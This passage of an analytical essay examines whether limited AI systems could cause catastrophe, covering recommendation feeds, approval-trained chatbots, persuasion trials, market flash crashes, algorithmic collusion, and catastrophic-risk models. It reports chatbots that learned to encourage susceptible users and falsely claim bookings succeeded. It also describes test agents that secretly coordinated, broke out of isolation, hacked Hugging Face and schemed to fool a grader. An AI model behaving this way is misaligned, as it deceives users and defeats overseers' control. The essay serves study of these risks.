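Someone who believes Russell can reasonably reply that three months is too short. If a feed moves people's attitudes by 0.005 standard deviations a month, the effect after three months is 0.015. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would usually miss an effect that small, because its margin of error is about 0.028 if it doesn't use participants' earlier answers. But if the monthly shifts simply added up, they would reach 0.6 standard deviations after ten years, a large change in a society's opinions.

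They may not add up. Let *b* be the monthly push and *k* the share of the accumulated effect that survives from one month to the next. The total then approaches

*b* / (1 − *k*).

If half of the effect fades every month, the total never exceeds 0.01 standard deviations, and even decades of exposure would make no practical difference. If 99 percent survives each month, the total approaches 0.5 standard deviations. A short trial that finds nothing can't distinguish these cases, so the dispute is mostly about *k*, the share of the effect that survives each month. Researchers can estimate *k* without waiting ten years. They can change people's feeds for a few weeks, then survey the same people again several months later.

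Recommendation algorithms may also have effects that no experiment on individuals can detect. When researchers change the feed of one person in ten thousand, politicians and newspapers still write for the algorithm that everyone else has. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's authors works, suggests that opinions about current issues change quickly, but that party identity may take much longer to change than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

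The trouble with this reply is that it works equally well against any null result, however long the trial. If three months is too short, somebody can say the same of three years. To keep the claim testable, its defenders need to say in advance how large they think the monthly push is and how quickly it fades. A null result then does count against them. If a three-month trial rules out any effect above 0.03 standard deviations, the push can't average more than 0.01 a month, which still allows a shift of 1.2 over ten years. A two-year trial with the same precision would lower that ceiling to 0.15. (Both figures assume that nothing fades and that the push stays constant.)

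Russell's mechanism also implies that users should become easier to predict the longer they use a feed, and more so if engineers trained it for long-term engagement. The feed experiments didn't measure this. Platforms have the users and data to test it by randomly assigning new users to feeds trained for short-term or long-term engagement, then checking every few months how well a fixed outside model predicts their clicks. If the two groups remained equally predictable after several years, that would be strong evidence against the mechanism.

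### Chatbots that learn to please

A chatbot can also learn from its users' reactions, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down they give its replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn as much approval as possible from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to go back to drugs. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior, and the others approved of sensible advice.

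Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them, and it encouraged them while behaving properly with everybody else. It relied on cues in the conversation, even when nothing in the text described these users as gullible. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be about 16 million people, though nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for bad advice.

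Training conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so this behavior doesn't require the long sequences that Russell's mechanism needs. The danger is also somewhat different, because the chatbot mostly learned which users would reward what, whereas Russell's feed changes its users so that they reward it more later. In another setting, which was closer to Russell's case, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to play down the drawbacks because users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards.

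Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the bad advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data. In another setting, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the team used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

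All of these users were language models that had been told what to reward. Williams and colleagues never tried the method on real people, partly because that might be unethical.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and people quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, including bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was slightly off before the release, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial had liked the new version.

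The episode confirms that a reward based on approval can make a widely used chatbot go wrong without anyone intending it. It also supports the view that a central fix can be fast, but this one was fast because the flattery was blatant and reached everyone, so thousands of people could compare their experiences. If the chatbot had misled only 2 percent of its users, and only in private conversations about their worst problems, the pattern might have taken much longer to notice.

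### Persuasion in a trial and influence in daily life

The strongest evidence that chatbots can change what people think comes from two sets of trials led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people's views nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no such conversation.

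The trials also showed that giving a model personal information about the user, which many people had feared would make it more persuasive, added less than one point to its effect. Instructions to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, apparently because they led the model to make more claims. But with those instructions, 62 percent of the same GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The team also made a small free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one by generating a dozen possible replies at each turn and sending the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. A company that blocks persuasion in its own chatbot therefore can't prevent it elsewhere.

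A year later the researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further, and they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

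Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. So these results can be explained without superhuman insight into people. This fits the scale argument, since a system with ordinary skill at arguing can still win by producing more arguments.

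Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the team went back to the participants in the attitude trials, typically about ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The extra generosity had also disappeared by the time people received a new bonus about four and a half months later. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the two sets of trials are comparable, most of the loss comes in the first month and a small effect lasts for months.

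People in these trials were paid to take part, and in 2026 they spent a median of 14 minutes discussing an assigned topic. Outside a study, people can just close a long political message from a stranger, so the number who stay to argue may matter more than how persuasive the argument is. If one adult in a hundred had such a conversation, an effect of 12.9 points would move average opinion by 0.13 points, and the 1.9 points that remained months later would move it by 0.02. A campaign's opponents could use the same tools, and some of the effects would then cancel out.

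Many people already choose to use chatbots, though, and some talk with them every day. A chatbot that consistently favored one side could reach those users without a campaign and repeat its message before the earlier effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations. Participants in their trials were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so users might not notice the slant.

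Another gap between these trials and Russell's argument is that the models argued for what researchers told them to. The trials are therefore evidence about what someone could do with a persuasive chatbot on purpose. The evidence that harmful influence can arise without anyone choosing it still comes from the simulations and the flattery episode.

### How much of Russell's claim holds up

Russell is right that there is an incentive for recommendation algorithms to change their users. It follows almost directly if a company rewards long-term engagement and people's tastes respond to what they see. In simulations, the algorithms learn to change those tastes without any understanding of their users. Russell is also right that feeds can change political opinions, at least on X.

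There is much less support for the claim that commercial feeds have learned to make people predictable or extreme. Both experiments that switched a whole feed between ranked and chronological order found no effect on hostility between the parties. Longer trials might find one, but until somebody runs them, this is a hypothesis with a good mechanism. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations on opinions about current issues is far too small to support claims about feeds causing the resurgence of fascism or the end of NATO.

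When it comes to scale, the result from X may be more troubling than the mechanism Russell proposed. A feed that pushed every user further in the direction she already leaned would drive people apart, but in an evenly divided country it would leave the average opinion roughly unchanged. X's algorithm moved people in the same direction, so the small shifts don't cancel out, even across many users. Seven weeks of using the feed didn't change which party people said they belonged to. But a close election doesn't depend on most people changing parties, and one company's ranking formula reaches all of its users at once.

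## What happens when automated systems react to one another

Programs that react to one another can go through hundreds of reactions before anybody notices the first, whereas a feed acts on people, who take weeks or years to change. Together, these programs can also have effects that no test of a single program would reveal.

### Why some disturbances grow

Suppose someone sells 100 shares in a company, which lowers the price by one cent. To limit their losses, several firms run programs that together sell 80 shares for every cent the price falls. Selling those 80 shares lowers the price by another 0.8 cents, so the programs sell 64 more, and so on. Each program's output, a sale, lowers the price that the other programs take as input.

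The *gain* of such a loop is the size of each round divided by the size of the round before, here 0.8. If the gain *g* is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the total number of shares sold approaches

100 / (1 − *g*),

which is 500. The loop has made the original sale five times as large, but it dies out by itself.

Now suppose a few buyers drop out, so that a sale of 100 shares lowers the price by 1.5 cents. The programs still sell 80 shares for each cent the price falls, so they respond to a sale of 100 shares by selling 120, and the gain is now 1.2.

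| Round of reactions | Shares sold, gain 0.8 | Shares sold, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sale | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 |
| 20 | 1 | 3,834 |

The programs are the same in both columns. A firm that tested them on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong, because the gain also depends on the number of buyers and on which programs everyone else is running.

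With a gain of 1.2, the size of the original sale hardly matters. A sale of 10 shares would reach the same volumes about 13 rounds later, or 1.3 seconds if each round takes a tenth of a second. Ten seconds after the original sale, when someone at one of the firms might just be noticing a problem, the next round would be about 8 billion shares. No company's shareholders could sell that many at such short notice, so something would have to stop the loop before then, and what matters in practice is what stops it and how much damage it does first.

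### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Markets offer the best evidence of how automated systems react to one another, because exchanges record every trade. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, suddenly dropped nearly 1,000 points. It then recovered most of the loss and ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the main findings to September 30 of that year. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

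Prices were already swinging that day, and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

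High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding much, bought some of these contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, the regulators found, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program sped up, even though fewer and fewer people wanted to own the contracts. One lesson the regulators drew was that high volume isn't a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large sale.

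By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The decline had already spread to individual shares, because some traders were buying cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if a price fell too far. By 3:08 most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

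To see whether the fastest programs changed their behavior during the crash, Kirilenko and his colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts from the three days before it and measured second by second how the traders' holdings moved with the price. This relationship stayed the same when prices fell. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they had far too little capacity to take on 75,000. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell further, they quickly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and his colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it.

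People still argue about how to divide the blame for the 2010 flash crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used software that day to place large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Whatever his share of the blame, none of the programs involved needed to be clever, and the mutual fund company's 9 percent rule took only simple arithmetic to follow.

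### What trading halts can and can't contain

During the five-second pause, traders could submit, change or withdraw orders, but no trades went through. The selling program therefore had no new trading volume to react to, and buyers had time to return. Halting trading interrupts the feedback loop and may also weaken the feedback when trading resumes.

But the pause covered only the E-mini, so individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Regulators responded within weeks with pauses for single stocks that moved more than 10 percent in five minutes.

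A trading halt can also worsen a fall if investors expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 percent fall. On January 7 the markets hit the second limit within minutes of reopening from the first pause. Investors had a reason to sell before the markets closed for the day. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

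Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million because of a software error on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new software started an old function that Knight no longer used. This function broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but the check for whether an order was complete no longer worked, so the function kept sending more. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

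Knight's software lacked the feedback that should have stopped it, whereas the Flash Crash was an amplifying loop. The people on hand didn't help much. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. As the losses mounted, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

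The new single-stock pauses did little to protect Knight, because each is triggered by one stock's price, whereas the firm's total holdings, spread over 154 companies, had got out of control. So a safeguard has to measure the right thing and cover everything connected to it. Exchanges can stop everyone in a market at once, but nobody has that power over two armed forces whose automated systems react to each other.

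### How pricing algorithms keep prices high without agreeing to

A loop can also settle into a harmful pattern and stay there. Such a pattern is harder to notice than a crash, especially if the companies involved are making more money.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated firms that set prices with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from Krueger's experiments. Each algorithm saw the previous round's prices, chose a new one and learned only from its own firm's profit. The algorithms couldn't message each other, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the firms' profits were typically 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

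The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price, to see what was holding prices up. Its rival cut its price in response, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next several rounds. An algorithm that undercuts its rival therefore gains some customers briefly but then earns less while prices recover, and both algorithms had learned that it wasn't worth it. Human managers can work this out too, but competition law generally targets agreements, and the algorithms had not made one.

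However, a shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to get through 500,000 rounds. Firms could train the algorithms in a simulation first, but then the results would depend on how well the simulation matched the firms' actual rivals.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use the software, so the paper inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behavior, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to its neighbors. Profit margins rose after adoption at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without them. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

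That pattern fits much better with software that weakens competition than with software that simply helps a station predict what drivers will pay, because a station with no competitors should gain from better predictions too. But the team couldn't look inside the algorithms, so nobody knows whether the software had learned to respond to price cuts the way Calvano's algorithms did.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which several Q-learning algorithms trade on private information about an asset's value. In some conditions, the algorithms learned to punish one another for trading too aggressively, much as the pricing algorithms did. In others, where there was a lot of random trading, they colluded without relying on punishment.

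Trading algorithms can stop competing aggressively because of a flaw in how they learn. If an algorithm trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of aggressive trading and stops doing it. A better learning algorithm would try again, but this one never collects the results that would correct its estimate. Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps repeating a choice that seems profitable and soon learns its real value. Aggressive trades have more variable results, so they are more likely to produce a loss that makes an algorithm abandon them permanently. Since all the algorithms share this flaw, they all become cautious and earn more than they would by competing.

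This is only a simulation, but it supports the scale argument unusually directly. The simulated harm arises because the systems are limited, and making them more capable might reduce it.

### AI agents in groups

A program that sets prices can affect its rivals only through prices, but AI agents, such as coding agents, can also write to each other, share files and divide up work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways this can go wrong into three kinds. Agents with the same goal can get in each other's way (*miscoordination*), agents with different goals can harm each other or bystanders (*conflict*), and agents can cooperate when people need them not to (*collusion*). The paper treats runaway feedback as a risk factor that can contribute to any of these.

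The largest known case of unwanted cooperation happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

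OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records for six days. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own technical report.

The agents began messaging one another about tasks that probably couldn't be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. On July 8, one stuck agent left a request for help in a shared software store, where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

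Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without doing the tasks. They could have submitted the codes and received full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and inferred that a grader would check their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents still spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that check worked.

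A few agents became managers. One of them had a large computing budget left and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some started signing their messages cryptographically. Agents with little budget left sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would be useful to the others.

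The agents also coordinated poorly at times. They overwrote each other's work, and one announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

On July 11 an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another agent confirmed it and posted the details. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. This looks like a feedback loop with a gain above 1, in which each posted success drew in more agents, which could then post successes of their own. But some of the activity came simply from new batches of agents that OpenAI had launched on July 10 and 11. It probably also helped that about 95 percent of the agents were copies of the same unreleased research model. The investigators suggest that this may be why the agents understood each other's cryptic messages so easily,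 and it also made them prone to the same mistakes. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

### What stopped the agents

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators identified by the investigators were gone by early that morning. Nobody has established why, but the investigators think an outside process probably shut the agents down, since the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the grader, and the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

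OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. It connected its agents with the break-in on July 20, a week after it ended, while following up an alert about something else the agents had done. It then shut down the test, and within days it had also stopped all work with the research model.

There had been earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed or failed to act on several signals, and OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

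- In May agents in training started leaving each other notes, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents running ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 4 the agents generated so much traffic that they knocked out the software store. OpenAI closed the security hole it found, wiped the store and restarted its tests on July 7. The agents had a new message board the following evening.

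OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages at the time. This is much like what happened with Knight's 97 emails, except that OpenAI had weeks to respond.

Some of the investigators' findings are less certain than the dates and message counts. Most of the records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors, and warn that the agents may have made the attackers' behavior look more innocent, or better coordinated, than it was.

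### Limited systems or poor security?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an awkward example for the scale argument, because it isn't clear that they were limited systems. They found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and broke into a company's working servers, which most people couldn't do. But they also spent days trying to outwit a grader that didn't exist. If such agents are close to general human ability, they aren't evidence of what limited systems do.

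The deployment was also tiny, with hundreds of agents and no customers. The agents were dangerous because they combined skill with autonomy and found access that nobody had meant to give them. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But they say it's difficult to tell how much the coordination helped, and the agents never achieved their main aim, which was to find a general way to fool the grader.

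A more skeptical reading is that the whole affair was a security failure. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI point out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, given the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, and kept them in a poorly secured environment. They add that training had rewarded undetected cheating. On this view, the agents were using familiar hacking tactics they had learned, which doesn't require them to have had a will of their own. In The Stack, Jason Keirstead, a technology executive at LangGuard AI, questions why agents in an isolated test had access to the shared service at all. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, attributes the incident to poor governance.

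OpenAI has some evidence for this reading. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product, and found that they could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1 percent of its previous level. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but the results suggest that existing methods could have prevented the attack.

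I think the skeptics are right about that, and that their point helps the scale argument more than it hurts it. The argument only requires a fault that people fail to correct in time, not software with a will of its own, and here a leading AI company had several alarms over two months and still learned of the attack a week late. Poor security also can't be the whole explanation, because it explains how the agents got out but does little to explain why they tried. OpenAI's review of the training records found that cheating and probing off-limits systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

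The skeptical reading does count against the stronger claim that nobody can contain agents like these any more. OpenAI says it is now building several independent barriers around its tests, so that an agent that gets through one still faces the others. If similar agents escape those too, it will be much harder to blame a badly built sandbox.

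## Whether widespread harm could become a permanent catastrophe

The markets recovered from the Flash Crash, the airlines from CrowdStrike's faulty update, and Hugging Face from the break-in. A rival took over Knight Capital within a year, but other firms picked up its business. In each case, people still had working institutions and used them to repair the damage. Under the scale argument, harm would become an existential catastrophe only if something permanently stopped people everywhere from making such repairs.

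### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's factories to make paperclips. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this *decisive* risk, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. She contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger, which can be modest if society is fragile enough, causes a collapse that can't be undone. She compares this gradual build-up to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

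Limited systems are unlikely to pose a decisive risk, so the scale argument has to rely on accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, in which five groups of harms have been building up for years.

| Harm | The world in 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreement about what is going on |
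| Insecurity | Hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small labs can design pathogens | Infrastructure, and trust in any message or record |
| Surveillance and lost trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do | Democratic institutions |
| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the wealth | Markets, and trade between rival American and Chinese blocs |
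| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling are routine | People's willingness to criticize those in power |

In one scenario, somebody uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash sets off riots. People who have spent years reading propaganda don't believe official instructions, which makes it harder to restore order. Conditions change so fast that small errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility.

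Some links in this story are stronger than others. Distrust would plausibly slow the response to a blackout, but surveillance and profiling hardly affect the collapse once it starts. The story also depends on a human attacker who can strike three continents, so it isn't purely about accidental harm from software.

### Why damage might build up faster than people repair it

Societies absorb several kinds of trouble at once all the time. For the harms to compound, each has to reduce people's ability to deal with the others. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes four ways this could happen:

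- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which leaves governments less able to act.
- Responding to one crisis uses up the people and money needed for the next, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Repeated disasters can also make people give up.
- Rich people can buy their way out of many of the harms, so those with the most power to fix things have the least reason to.
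- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out effects that work in the opposite direction, such as a dramatic AI accident that might lead to careful regulation, which would then reduce other harms. Aviation became safe largely this way. Harms can therefore also make a society better at preventing further harm, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

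Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the threshold for collapse lies, but a toy model can show what such a threshold would be. Let *D* be the share of society's working capacity that is out of action. AI knocks out a further *h* each year, and people repair it at a yearly rate of

*D*(1 − *D*).

Repairs are proportional to the first factor because people can only repair what is broken, and to the second because they need working institutions to do it. When 20 percent of institutions are not working, repairs run at 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points a year. If *h* is also 16 points, the damage stays at 20 percent.

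| New damage per year (*h*) | Damage settles at | Collapse begins above | Sudden shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 21 points | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 24 points | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| More than 25 points | It never settles | No threshold | None |

In the top row, a blackout that knocks out another 30 points raises the damage to 50 percent, and society recovers. With *h* at 24 points, the same blackout raises the damage to 70 percent, where new damage outpaces repairs, and it keeps growing until nothing works. The yearly harm is only 1.5 times that in the top row, but a shock one third the size is enough to cause collapse.

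These numbers and the repair formula are invented. If undamaged places could send help, for example, the threshold would be higher. But the model shows that the accumulative hypothesis is coherent. A society could look stable for years to someone who watched only the yearly harm, even as its safety margin shrank.

Feeds, chatbots and trading programs need electricity, chips and paying customers, so a real collapse would shut most of them down. In the model, *h* would then drop to zero, and society would recover from anything short of total destruction. It would go from 95 percent damage to 20 percent in between four and five years, which is unrealistically fast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a related criticism of Kasirzadeh's account, which it says assumes uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power.

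Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more tightly connected, citing Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, with no undamaged region left to send help. But it doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild, and most economies recovered from Covid within a few years.

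There may be an inherent reason to find accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, although she concludes that there is none. A hostile superintelligence would still be there after the catastrophe to prevent recovery, whereas a content feed would not.

### What could make the loss permanent

If limited AI systems stop working when society stops functioning, the damage can be permanent only if something else makes it last. The related accounts differ mainly on what that would be.

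A permanent catastrophe could come from a danger that has nothing to do with AI, even if AI helped make it possible. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Ord's idea of a *risk factor*. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. They suggest that AI is already a risk factor because it shifts power among states, companies and citizens. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted news outlets there and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments that can't control such companies may find it harder to protect the public. Countries that believe they are in an AI race may also cooperate less on other dangers.

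This account needs no AI beyond what existed in 2022, which makes it the best fit for the scale argument. However, the size of the effect depends on the other dangers. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carry a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe this century, and AI raises that chance by a tenth, then AI adds 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500. That increase would justify a great deal of effort, but about nine tenths of the risk from those dangers would exist without AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also do not subtract the ways in which AI might help, such as faster vaccine development, so it is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

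In another account, the AI systems themselves survive and people can't get rid of them. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, points out that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see what works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects institutions to depend more and more on measurable targets as AI gets better at hitting them. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and a company might increase profits by manipulating its customers.

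At first people notice the problem and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this stops working once society is too complicated for anyone to understand without AI, because people then have to leave the choice of measures to AI systems that are themselves pursuing measurable targets. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so reasonable observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and they may never all agree that it has.

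A feed trained for clicks is a mild early case of this. But Christiano also assumes that AI reasoning becomes much stronger than human reasoning across most of society, and the second half of his essay adds further assumptions. There, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if much of it failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then starts a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano says this differs from an ordinary accident mainly because it leaves behind powerful systems too sophisticated for people to remove. That fills the gap in Kasirzadeh's story, but it drops the assumption that the systems are limited.

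Society might also never collapse, in which case the AI systems would keep running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, that power shrinks. This could happen without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

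Countries that live on oil offer a rough comparison. Political scientists have long argued that governments with oil money need their taxpayers less and tend to be less answerable to them. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it remains one. So people can lose economic leverage without losing political power, provided they use their votes and courts to protect it while they still can. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is most worrying if those institutions also come to depend on AI, because people could then lose economic and political power together.

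*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people who have lost their jobs can't afford basic necessities. Nobody knows where the threshold is in this case either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the tipping points among the research questions that Kulveit and his colleagues leave open, along with how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

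Researchers can already look for small-scale signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations for cases where relying on AI may distort a user's picture of reality or lead to value judgments that aren't really the user's own. The paper distinguishes these cases from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit's team describes. It also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, which would give some warning.

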